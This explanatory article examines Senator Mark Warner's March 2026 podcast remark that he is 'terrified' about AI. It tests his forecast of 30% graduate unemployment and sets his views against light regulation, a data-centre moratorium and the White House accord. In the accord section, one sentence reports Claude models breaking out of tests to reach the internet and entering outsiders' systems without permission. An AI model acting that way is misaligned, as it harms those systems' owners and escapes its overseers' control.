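# Senator Mark Warner's March 2026 warning that he is "terrified" about AI

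## What Warner said, and what he was asked

Mark Warner, a Democratic United States senator from Virginia, is vice chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. On 25 March 2026 the Big Technology Podcast released a 48-minute interview in which he told its host, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, that neither government nor society was ready for artificial intelligence. When Kantrowitz doubted that Congress could move fast enough, Warner replied that he wanted to be more optimistic but was terrified. Kantrowitz put that reply in the headline of an article the same week, Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*.

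Warner came to politics from the technology business. He invested early in mobile telephones, co-founded the company that became Nextel, a wireless carrier, and put money into hundreds of start-ups, according to his office's *Senator Warner bio* (2026). He also founded and ran a venture capital firm, Columbia Capital (Munis, 2026, *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years*). He was governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and won his Senate seat in November 2008. When he spoke to Kantrowitz, he was near the end of his third term and campaigning for a fourth, which he won on 3 November 2026 by beating the Republican Bert Mizusawa (Blair, 2026, *Mark Warner wins fourth US Senate term*). He has said this term will be his last (Pope, 2026, *Warner wins handily in what he says will be his last term*).

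Kantrowitz writes Big Technology, a one-person newsletter about the largest technology companies, and was previously a senior technology reporter at BuzzFeed News. He had interviewed Warner once before, in January 2022. He asked then why senators who talked so much about regulating the big technology companies had done so little, as he explained in Big Technology's *Congress Needs To Stop Day Trading, Says Sen. Mark Warner*.

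Kantrowitz came back four years later with much the same question, but more anxious. People in and around the leading AI companies had told him that progress was exponential, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in every period, so each step is larger than the last. He said he had taken such talk for marketing until a couple of months earlier, and now gave it at least some chance of being true. In the article he acknowledged that predictions of mass job losses had so far failed and that US unemployment stood at 4.4%. But he argued that the government should already be planning for even a small chance of AI taking over large parts of office work, and he wanted to know whether it was.

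### The conversation in order

The transcript of the Big Technology Podcast's *Senator Mark Warner* (2026) is machine-made and has errors (the name of Anthropic's AI model Claude is once transcribed as "Clyde"). It is fairly reliable for the order of subjects but not for exact wording, for which Kantrowitz's article is safer.

Kantrowitz began by asking whether ordinary members of Congress had any sense that drastic action might become necessary. "I don't think the government's ready. I don't think society's ready," Warner answered. He expected the worst of the economic disruption in the next three to five years. He thought AI executives had started to tone down their forecasts to avoid frightening people. He also described what companies were telling him privately about cutting internships and first-year jobs, and predicted that unemployment among recent graduates would rise from about 9%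 to 30%.

The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. It excludes anyone who has stopped looking, such as a graduate who gives up on applications. Displacement is narrower, covering only existing jobs lost to AI and not jobs that employers never create because of it. Warner gave an example of each effect. A midsized firm had cut a back-office team from 23 people to three, which is displacement if the other 20 lost their jobs rather than moving to other work. A law firm had decided not to hire any first-year associates for the time being. Nobody there lost a job, but new law graduates who had expected to start at the firm did not get one. Warner wanted federal statisticians to measure both effects.

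Kantrowitz asked how many of the hundred senators even know what Claude is. Claude is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and Warner estimated that about half a dozen such systems were making major advances. He then turned to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the two men set aside for later.

Kantrowitz then suggested that the country had come through social media more or less all right, and Warner disagreed. He had worked with Republicans on bills to regulate it, including one to let users carry their data from one platform to another, but none had become law. He complained that the companies favoured regulation only until someone wrote actual rules. He considered the problem of social media tiny compared with AI. The Trump administration wanted to move as fast as possible to beat China. Warner agreed that America had to beat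 China, but he found it frightening to do so with no thought for "guardrails", his usual word for legal limits and safety requirements that stop short of a ban. He also worried that populists of the left and right might combine to stifle the technology. Helping to prevent a bad outcome was probably his main reason for seeking one more term.

When asked how high a priority AI was for his colleagues, Warner said that faced with something complicated "you want to try to punt on that". He said the temptation then was to reach for a simple answer, such as a one-year moratorium on building data centres, the large computing sites that train and run AI. He asked the industry to help design and pay for support for displaced workers.

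About a quarter of an hour in, Kantrowitz asked about speed, and he later used Warner's answer in his headline. Warner then talked about faked nude images, chatbots that had allegedly encouraged suicides, and people who fall in love with chatbots. Returning to jobs, he said that business is the most popular major at many public universities and that the analyst jobs it leads to were disappearing, so perhaps AI companies should pay students to train as nurses. AI executives had told him that building data centres would employ plenty of tradespeople, but he expected the number to be fairly small and the boost to be short. He did not want to stop adults from having romances with chatbots, but he thought a bigger warning label was reasonable. That led him to the loss of a shared sense of what is true, and then to the coming election.

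Kantrowitz then read out some polls. One was an NBC News (2026) survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% of the voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, 34% thought the opposite, and 26% viewed AI favourably. Warner expected the public's anger to fall on data centres first, as a stand-in for everything else people dislike about AI. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its politicians were arguing over whether to take between $500 million and $1 billion a year from the industry. Warner advised the companies to offer the money before anyone forced them to.

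After a break, 33 minutes in, the conversation turned to war. The Pentagon had moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a government finding that a supplier is a security risk, which restricts its use in defence work. Warner thought little of Anthropic's negotiating skills, but he objected to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, being able to ruin an American company on his own authority. On the day the episode came out, he and five colleagues also wrote to six AI companies about their military contracts, according to his office's announcement, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026). Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said he did not know whether the Pentagon was building an AI programme to watch Americans, and that he ought to know. He could see the case for letting a system fire without a person's approval to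 defend an aircraft carrier from incoming missiles, but found the case for attacking that way much harder to make.

Kantrowitz then asked about Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven system helps the military choose targets, and about the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Warner wanted independent experts to check what such companies do for the government, and a full investigation of the strike before anyone drew conclusions. The last long exchange, from about the 43rd minute, was about share trading by members of Congress, the other subject of their 2022 conversation. Warner opposed it and said his own holdings were in a blind trust. He ended by asking listeners to send him policy ideas. Earlier, he had said that neither the companies nor the policy experts had given him a convincing plan for retraining.

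### What "terrified" referred to

Kantrowitz writes in the article that he asked Warner whether Congress was ready to act fast enough to match the speed of AI. "I want to be more optimistic," Warner replied. "But I am terrified."

In the recording, Kantrowitz said he was not reassured that the Senate would move at the necessary speed. Warner answered that he could not name policymakers anywhere who had worked the problem out. He listed some of his own bills, including one to set up a commission on the future economy, and called them "small incremental steps when it very much could be the holy shit moment". Just before saying he was terrified, he added that Donald Trump, as a disruptor, might have been useful here if he had any empathy or willingness to collaborate.

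Warner never said exactly what terrified him, but the natural reading is that he meant Congress's ability to respond in time. Kantrowitz had by then been asking about Congress for nearly fifteen minutes: whether its members were aware, whether they knew what Claude was, how high they ranked the issue and whether they could act in time. Warner had just said that his bills were too small for the occasion. He then made an aside about Trump before using the word "terrified", so a listener could also take it as a comment on the president, or on the state of things generally. Kantrowitz takes it to be about Congress in his summary of the episode, where he promises to explain why Warner is "more frightened than reassured about Congress's ability to respond at speed".

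Warner used the word "terrified" twice more. Moments later, he applied it to parents, repeating a visitor's observation about what they discuss when they get together. Ten years ago it was globalisation, and five years ago it was whether their children were addicted to social media. Now, he said, they are terrified that their children have done everything right and gone to college, but will find no job at the end of it. So although Warner called himself terrified because of the slowness of Congress, the harm he had in mind when he complained about it was lost jobs.

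Warner used the word "terrified" again about six minutes later, when answering the question about chatbot romances. This time he named a specific fear, foreign disruption of the 2026 election, and added Trump's talk of a federal takeover of elections. He conceded that nobody had yet used deepfakes, realistic AI forgeries of a person's face or voice, on a massive scale. But he thought one serious failure could be enough for voters who were already losing faith in the system.

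Kantrowitz had asked Warner about legislators, but Kantrowitz's headline joins the first of these remarks to the words "on AI's Risks". The quotation is accurate, and the question is clear from the article. Someone who sees only the headline, though, will probably think that the technology itself terrifies Warner, perhaps even that he was talking about machines escaping human control.

### Alarm in the short run, optimism in the long run

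Warner also told Kantrowitz that he still believed in AI's long-run value and expected it to bring medical breakthroughs and new kinds of work. At a conference on AI and education the same month, he called himself an "AI optimist with a big asterisk", according to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Asterisk of Optimism* (2026). The day before the podcast came out, Munis heard him call himself "a pro-AI, pro-tech guy" at the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of Washington policymakers and Silicon Valley executives.

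Warner worries about the disruption from AI partly because he wants its benefits. He fears what the public will do to AI if the next few years go badly. He told the forum that if the country mishandled the transition, the gains in innovation and health care "could get snuffed out".

It also explains why he wants AI regulated but not halted. Five days before the podcast, in *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), he said the White House's proposals lacked "significant substance" and called for laws on children's privacy and fake intimate images. But he told Kantrowitz that development could not be reversed, because if America shut down its AI industry, the models could move to anyone else with the computers to run them. He repeated the point in July, when he proposed that the government test frontier models before their release. He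 planned to tell the Senate, "We're not putting this genie back in the bottle," according to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026).

Warner was in the middle of a campaign and may have had reasons to sound frightened. Curi wrote that he had made AI a defining issue of his race, and the polls Kantrowitz read out suggest that alarm was not risky with voters. But he rejected a data-centre moratorium while political pressure for one was mounting in his state, which is hard to explain as pandering. His alarm also grew after the podcast. Three weeks later, in Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire' moment* (2026), he said he had gone from "interested" in AI to "concerned" to "oh my gosh", and was now at "literally, hair on fire".

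## His forecast of 30% graduate unemployment, and his grounds for it

Warner had been forecasting mass unemployment among graduates for months before he spoke to Kantrowitz, and he had raised his estimate over that time. In mid-November 2025 he told Bloomberg reporters that the rate could reach 25% within two to three years, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq's *AI Risks Leaving 25% of New College Grads Jobless, Senator Says* (2025). He gave a similar figure, "20, 25%", in an undated video interview transcribed in Gigafact's *Mark Warner*. He expected AI to take graduates' entry-level jobs. Fore's *Unemployment could hit 25% among recent grads and trigger ‘unprecedented’ social disruption* (2025) quotes him asking on CNBC how anyone would reach mid-career without the "front end of the pipeline".

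In February 2026, at the opening of an office in Arlington, Virginia, Warner predicted a surge in graduate unemployment but gave no figure. He said the wider disruption would come over the "next two to five to seven years", according to ARLnow's *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI*. On 24 March he told the Hill and Valley Forum, "I will bet anybody in the audience that goes to 30 or 35%," and predicted this would happen within two years. In the podcast released the next day, he gave the figure as 30% but no date for it, saying only in general that the worst disruption would come in three to five years. On 16 April he told Semafor's conference that the rate would be 30% within two years.

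Munis heard him explain the increase at the forum by saying the transition would be "exponentially bigger and quicker than even what I believed five months ago". Five months earlier he had been saying about 25%.

He does not seem to have lowered the number since. A June video item on the Chinese portal Sina, 新浪网's *美参议员警告AI将致毕业生失业率飙至30%* (2026), reported him predicting 30% in 2028 and warning of the anger of parents and grandparents who had spent $250,000 on a degree. Only Dogwood's *AI to Cause Recent College Grad Unemployment to Hit 30% by 2038*, about his remarks at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, gives a different year. This is much more likely to be a slip for 2028, by Warner or the reporter, than a ten-year delay in his forecast.

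### Where the 9% came from

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 with a bachelor's degree. When Warner spoke to Bloomberg, the latest figure was 9.3%, for August 2025, up from 7.4% two years earlier. Fore called it the highest since 2014 outside the pandemic. The September figure was 9.7%, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

By March 2026, "about 9%" was out of date. The rate in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rate* (2026) series had fallen to 5.7% in December and was 7.3% in February, the latest month available when the podcast came out. The March rate, released nine days later, was 4.3%.

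Much of that fall was seasonal. The bureau does not adjust this series for the time of year, and every summer a new class of graduates starts looking for work at once. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education runs nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. The series is also volatile, and a drop of three points between February and March probably owes more to chance variation in a small survey sample than to a burst of hiring.

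So the fair comparison is with the same month a year earlier. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rate at 8.9% in June 2026, 8.1% in July and 7.8% in August. The August rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the August 2025 figure Warner had been quoting.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a different and steadier measure in *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, with data back to 1990. It covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Many of them have had several years to find a job, so the rate is usually lower. It was 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025 and, according to Quartz (2026), unchanged in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it had fallen to 5.2%, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs* (2026).

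Both measures are valid, but Warner has never said which one he is betting on. Munis compared Warner's bet with a current rate of 5.6%, close to the New York Fed's figure. A rise from 5.6% to 35% would be sixfold, while a rise from 9% to 30% would be a little more than threefold. The month also matters, because two years from Warner's March and April remarks is spring 2028, and the rate for the youngest graduates tends to be low in spring.

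On either measure, 30% would be far outside recent experience. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) puts the rate for recent graduates at around 7% in mid-2010, after the financial crisis, when nearly 10% of all workers were unemployed. Both rates spiked again in 2020. Warner forecast more than four times the 2010 graduate rate without forecasting a recession.

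### What 30% would take

The number of jobs at stake can be hard to see from an unemployment rate, so this section converts the forecast into jobs. It assumes a group of 100 recent graduates who are working or looking for work, none of whom gives up looking.

| Change in the unemployment rate | Employed before | Employed after | Fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% to 25% (his November 2025 forecast) | 91 | 75 | 18% |
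| 9% to 30% (the podcast) | 91 | 70 | 23% |
| 5.7% to 30% (New York Fed measure, early 2026) | 94.3 | 70 | 26% |
| 5.6% to 35% (top of his March bet) | 94.4 | 65 | 31% |

In practice, some graduates who lost work would stop looking for it. If a third did, employment would have to fall by about 30%, not 23%, to raise the unemployment rate from 9% to 30%. Fairlie and Wu found that counting graduates who want a job but are not actively searching adds nearly two percentage points to the rate.

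Most of Warner's examples are of firms that have stopped hiring, and a hiring freeze would only slowly raise unemployment in a group as wide as the New York Fed's, which covers graduates aged 22 to 27. A 25-year-old who had a job in 2026 will still be in the group in 2028, and will probably still be employed unless he is laid off. If the group has equal numbers of graduates at each age, and the freeze hurts only the two classes that graduate before the deadline, about 79% of those two classes would have to be unemployed for the whole group to reach 30%. Among graduates aged 20 to 24, nearly all of whom are at least 22, the same calculation gives about 40%. That would be catastrophic, but a hiring freeze could conceivably cause it. For the New York Fed's measure to reach 30%, employers would also have to lay off many people they had already hired.

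Graduates can also take worse jobs. Someone who wanted to be an analyst and now waits tables counts as employed. The New York Fed classes graduates as underemployed if they work in an occupation that does not usually require a degree. The underemployed share of employed recent graduates rose from 41.5% in the first quarter of 2026 to 42.5% in the third, while unemployment fell. Warner could be right that AI is closing off the careers graduates trained for and still lose his bet on unemployment.

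He named an early test himself. The hiring season before the May graduation would be "very telling", he told the Big Technology Podcast. Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with the four summers before it and found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, even after adding those who wanted work but were not searching. (Whether AI is hurting young workers in particular occupations is a separate question, on which economists disagree.)

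The New York Fed's rate is not on course either. It would have to rise by about a percentage point a month to get from 5.6% in March 2026 to 30% two years later. Steady exponential growth would start more slowly but would still have put the rate near 8% by August, and instead it fell. The rise Warner predicted had not begun, but this does not refute him, because about sixteen months remained in December 2026 and he expects change to come suddenly.

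### What employers told him

Warner's main evidence is what employers have told him in private. Some of it sounds worse in the recording than in Kantrowitz's article. Warner said the law students shut out by the firm that paused its hiring had already received offers. He also said well-known companies were halving or ending their intakes of interns and first-year staff. When Kantrowitz asked whether the law firm's jobs were going away because of AI, Warner said they were.

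There is good reason to take this seriously. The people talking to Warner decide whom to hire, and they know their plans months before statisticians do. A firm can hire fewer graduates without announcing layoffs, so the public may not hear about it. Warner also invested in technology companies for years, so he presumably hears from more executives than most senators do and can better tell when one is bluffing.

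But nobody can check the accounts, because Warner named none of the firms. They are also a skewed sample, because an executive who has cut a team from 23 people to three is more likely to talk about hiring with a senator known to worry about AI than one who hired the usual number of graduates. The man with the back office was plainly boasting ("Isn't that amazing?") and may have exaggerated. Warner does not quote him saying whether any of the other 20 people were recent graduates. The law firm had only paused its hiring and could resume next year.

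Counterexamples are easy to find. Amazon plans to hire 11,000 interns and junior employees, according to *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, journalist Casey Newton's interview with Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud-computing business. Neither this example nor the law firm proves much about the whole economy.

Warner also said that Amazon had announced 11,000 job losses and denied that any were due to AI. He gave no source for that figure, which is the same as the number of junior hires in Newton's headline. He may have confused the two, so the figure is not safe to rely on.

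He clearly did not believe the denial, which exposes a problem with his evidence. If companies that blame AI for their cuts support the forecast, and companies that say AI had nothing to do with them are hiding something, then no company's statement can count against it. But Warner was also wary of claims that AI was the cause. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, had said he was cutting 40% of his staff because of AI, and Warner remarked that nobody could know for sure whether that was true.

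### Share prices and the trillions

Warner also cited the stock market, saying that new releases of Anthropic's Claude had driven down the shares of software companies and then of human resources companies. He argued that markets move that fast only when investors expect an industry's basic economics to change.

They may well expect that, but a software company can lose its value without its customers employing fewer people. If businesses can use Claude to build software they used to buy, they save money and their suppliers' profits fall. The fall in human-resources shares is slightly better evidence for Warner, because much of that industry charges customers by the number of staff they have, so investors who foresaw smaller workforces would sell. But they would also sell if they only foresaw a cheaper competitor. Warner noted that software shares had since recovered a little.

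His broader argument was that private investors were putting "not billions, but trillions" into AI and would not do so without expecting a return. He was answering companies like Amazon that deny cutting jobs because of AI. Wages are one of the largest costs for most businesses, so if AI is to earn back such sums, a good part of the money will probably have to come out of payrolls.

A 10% return on $1 trillion is $100 billion a year. If all of that came from employers cutting staff who cost them $100,000 each, about a million jobs would go, and more if the savings also had to cover AI companies' running costs. A million jobs is only 0.8% of the roughly 125 million that Munis gives as the US total. Even several trillion dollars would imply a loss of a few per cent of all jobs. Warner's forecast requires a loss of about a quarter of jobs among recent graduates, so he also has to assume that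 the losses would fall mainly on them.

Investors may also be expecting new revenue. They could profit from subscriptions, new drugs, or tools that let the same staff produce more, without anyone losing a job. CNBC reported that OpenAI's trial of advertising was already bringing in more than $100 million a year, which is tiny compared with a trillion dollars but comes from advertisers, not from savings on wages. Warner conceded that health-care breakthroughs and new kinds of jobs might account for some of the expected return. Investors are also sometimes wrong, and the trillions are at most evidence of what they hope will happen eventually, whereas Warner's forecast was for 2028.

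### Whether AI executives are holding back

Warner told the Hill and Valley Forum that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the other AI evangelists were "literally consciously pulling back on their predictions" so as not to frighten people. That would explain why they have recently sounded calmer than he does, which could otherwise suggest that 30% is too high.

The public record partly supports him. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Munis reports that Amodei has since avoided specific predictions about the scale of job losses, and that in a 20,000-word essay in January 2026 he wrote only of "unusually painful" disruption. Altman went further in February 2026, playing down the losses already reported by saying that some companies were "AI-washing" their layoffs, meaning they blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

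Warner lacks evidence of the motive. Kantrowitz asked him whether AI executives were telling him things privately that they would not say in public. Warner mentioned AI chiefs in passing, then turned to the law firm and the internships, which are stories about AI's customers. In April he told Semafor that most chief executives were privately describing larger job losses than they admitted to, but he did not name any of them either.

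Altman, at least, may have a simpler reason for lowering his forecast. Fairlie and Wu note that he has said he expected AI to have displaced more people by now than it has. If that is why he lowered it, he is not concealing anything. Kantrowitz also once suspected that frightening predictions were a form of marketing, in which case the calmer ones may be closer to what the executives really think. Warner has also been inconsistent. In WTOP's *What kind of impact is AI having on jobs?*, he attributed much of the public's dislike of AI to what the industry's leaders keep saying about jobs, but in the same interview he said he was "terrified" about job dislocation over the next five years.

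A number like 30% might come from Amodei's older forecast, though Warner has never shown how he calculated his. According to the New York Fed's figures for the third quarter of 2026, about 95 of every 100 recent graduates in the labour force had jobs, and about 55 of those jobs were of a kind that usually requires a degree. If all 55 were the entry-level office jobs Amodei had in mind, half of them disappeared, and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would be about 32%. But the 55 include nursing and teaching jobs, which are not office jobs, and some of the displaced would surely find other work. If half of them did, the rate would be about 19%.

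Chief financial officers, who approve hiring budgets, expected far smaller losses in 2026. Munis cites a survey in which they expected AI to eliminate 0.4% of jobs that year, or about 502,000. Warner might answer that executives play down such losses. But if all of them fell on a group that held about 2.2 million jobs, that group would lose 23% of its jobs. For Warner and the finance chiefs both to be right, the losses would have to fall almost entirely on the youngest graduates, or speed up greatly after 2026. The 0.4% is also a forecast of jobs lost, so it may leave out firms that, like Warner's law firm, stop hiring graduates.

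## Three rival views: light regulation, a halt to data centres, and pacing AI development

Warner wants laws on AI but doesn't want to stop its development, so he has opponents on both sides. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress think most new rules would do more harm than good. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want to stop the construction of data centres until safeguards are in place. In the second half of 2026, people inside the AI companies argued that the industry should keep building, but that governments should limit how fast it uses AI to create more powerful AI.

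### Light regulation

The fullest statement of the administration's position is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, five days before the podcast. It is a short list of laws the administration would like Congress to pass. It is not binding and gives no orders to federal agencies, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

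The White House's main request is for Congress to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development, or penalise a developer because someone else broke the law with its model. They would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and their power to decide where data centres go. The White House also asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new AI regulator.

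The administration did want some protections. It asked for age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, and for features to reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It also wanted Congress to make sure that new data centres do not raise households' electricity bills, and that national-security agencies have the skill to understand frontier models. The White House asked for little on jobs beyond AI training within existing education programmes and more federal study of "task-level workforce realignment". That phrase suggests that officials expected AI to change people's jobs more than eliminate them.

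One argument for this approach is the cost of complying with different state laws. An AI company generally offers the same model nationwide, so fifty legislatures could impose fifty sets of requirements on it, and the strictest large state might in practice set the rules for the rest. The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". David Sacks, the White House's "AI and crypto czar", told Fox News that such a patchwork could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

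The rest of the case is about China. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the winner of the race would build its values into AI. The committee's *We Must Do Both* quotes him as saying that in China's hands AI would be "a tool for global surveillance and control". *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the policy as "try-first" and the contest with China as an "AI Cold War".

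Cruz's precedent is the early internet, which President Bill Clinton chose to regulate with a "light touch". It is a good precedent if the aim is to produce successful companies, since American firms came to dominate the internet. But it will not persuade Warner, who thinks Congress made a mistake by failing to regulate social media and is about to repeat it with AI.

Warner responded to the framework the day it came out. He said it lacked substance and called it "worse than silent" on AI-generated disinformation. He also objected to pre-emption, and his office pointed out that the Senate had defeated the administration's last attempt at it 99 to 1. That 2025 vote was on a single proposal, so it does not show that 99 senators would reject every national standard.

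His complaint about national security is harder to answer. The Senate Intelligence Committee had passed bills two years in a row requiring agencies to plan for foreign enemies' use of AI, and Trump's allies in Congress had removed those provisions both times. The White House was now asking Congress for something similar.

Sacks had not softened his position by late May, when he wrote on X that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 2 June Trump issued an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump in September to publish the arrangements for reviewing frontier models under that order. The groups accepted that the reviews would be voluntary but objected to their secrecy.

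### "Fearmongering" and regulatory capture

By autumn, much of the alarm was coming from the technology industry itself, and some Republicans found that suspicious. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI could lead to "a billion deaths". Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called this "incredibly irresponsible" and accused Gates of fearmongering, according to Fox News' *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates' 'fearmongering' AI warning* (2026). Angus King, an independent from Maine, replied that some people in the AI industry had suggested a 10% chance of human extinction, which would be worse. The Democrat Elizabeth Warren said she was worried about Republican leaders sending everyone home and letting AI companies do as they liked.

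Cornyn suspected "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. He feared that a frightened public would demand regulation, that a few leading AI companies would shape it, and that smaller competitors could not afford to comply. Sacks made the same charge in November against a plan by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

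The charge of regulatory capture is economically plausible, because a safety test costs a small company about as much as a large one, and the large one can spread the cost over far more customers. But the effect depends on whom the rules cover. If they cover only developers of frontier models, they would burden a challenger about to catch up with Anthropic but not a start-up that builds an app on top of Claude. And Gates could be right about the danger even if regulation made Microsoft richer, since who gains from a warning does not settle whether it is true.

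The concern about regulatory capture also applies to the administration's own approach. A captured regulator at least has legal powers that a later government could use against the industry, whereas under "industry-led standards" the companies write the rules from the start.

### The White House accord

The administration put that approach into practice on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six leading AI companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI of any kind.

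*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. The companies also promised to stop their models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic alone had already reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into outsiders' systems without permission.

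The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They then agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

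Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Warner criticised this reliance on self-regulation. He said the companies were warning that AI was outpacing their safeguards, and the president's answer was to rename AI and "tell the companies developing it to regulate themselves". *Warner Warns AI Risks 'No Longer Theoretical'* (Gatz, 2026) contrasts the accord with a bill Warner had co-sponsored five days earlier, which would fine developers up to $250,000 a day for each violation.

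He is right that the accord creates no legal duties. The phrase "regulate themselves" is only slightly unfair, because although the scheme uses outside auditors, each company chooses and pays its own. Companies listed on the stock exchange also hire their own auditors, but the law requires those audits and punishes those who falsify them, which gives investors some protection. By contrast, an AI company could dismiss its auditor for finding too much without breaking any law, although it would be breaking a promise to the president.

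The accord's defenders can fairly point to its speed. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors in place about three months after signing, whereas Congress had "yet to agree on meaningful safeguards" when PBS News interviewed Warner in mid-September (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). The accord's measures may also become law. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to legislate them, and *Warner unveils AI legislative package* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner told Virginia reporters in July that even this administration was coming round to mandatory testing.

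### A halt to building

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez unveiled their bill on 25 March 2026, the day the podcast came out. It would impose a nationwide data-centre moratorium until "strong national safeguards" on AI are in place, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). The moratorium would cover new construction, so developers could still train and run models in existing data centres.

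Sanders told the journalist Katie Drummond in an interview that he proposed the moratorium because the people pushing AI are the wealthiest in the world, such as Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, and "could care less about the needs of ordinary people". His objection is therefore mainly about power, and it would stand even if Warner's forecast of graduate unemployment proved much too high.

Sanders's opponents tend to overlook that a halt to building would also be practical to enforce. Data centres are too big, and need too much power, to be built in secret, while software is easy to copy and hard to inspect. A halt is therefore an obvious first step for anyone who wants to slow the industry but doubts that Congress can write good rules for software. It would also give the companies a reason to want safeguards passed quickly, because delay would cost them money.

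Asked about the idea at an Axios conference the same day, Warner said, "That would be idiocy." He added that a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker", and that it was ridiculous to think anyone could stuff the genie back into the bottle. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, agreed, writing that "A moratorium is China First", according to the Latin Times. In April Warner told Semafor's conference that he probably should not have used the word "idiocy", but he still opposed a moratorium because "these tools are already unleashed into the world".

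The argument about the genie is weak against this bill, which would leave existing models alone and limit only the computing power available for the next ones. The argument about China is stronger, because if American companies cannot build at home they will look for sites abroad, and Chinese companies will carry on regardless. How much this matters depends on how long the halt lasts, and the bill ties its end to safeguards, not to a date. Warner has spent years watching Congress fail to pass even a law on children's safety online. If Congress did no better on AI, the moratorium could last for years.

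Warner's low opinion of Congress gives him a better argument against the moratorium than his argument that the genie is out of the bottle, though he does not seem to have used it. Sanders could answer that Congress fails because the industry lobbies against every bill, and that a moratorium would change what the industry lobbies for. Nobody can say which of them is right without trying a moratorium, and being wrong would do serious harm.

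Warner would rather set conditions on building data centres. In a newsletter to supporters, he wrote that he wants them to pay for the grid upgrades they need, supply their own clean power and be built away from houses. He also wants local governments to publish their agreements with developers. He told Virginia reporters in July that not knowing what their local government has given away drives people "the craziest".

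### What the public thinks

Voters' dislike of data centres is the moratorium's main political asset. In the NBC News poll, most voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. On the Big Technology Podcast, Kantrowitz read out a Pew Research Center poll on what Americans think data centres do.

| Effect of data centres on | Mostly bad | Mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
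| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life for people nearby | 30% | 6% |

Kantrowitz rightly called these numbers terrible for the industry, but between 56% and 64% of people gave neither answer on each question. At the time of the interview, most Americans had not made up their minds about data centres, though those who had were overwhelmingly against them.

Later evidence points the same way. AP-NORC published a poll in October 2026 titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) that voters sided against the industry in nearly every one. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

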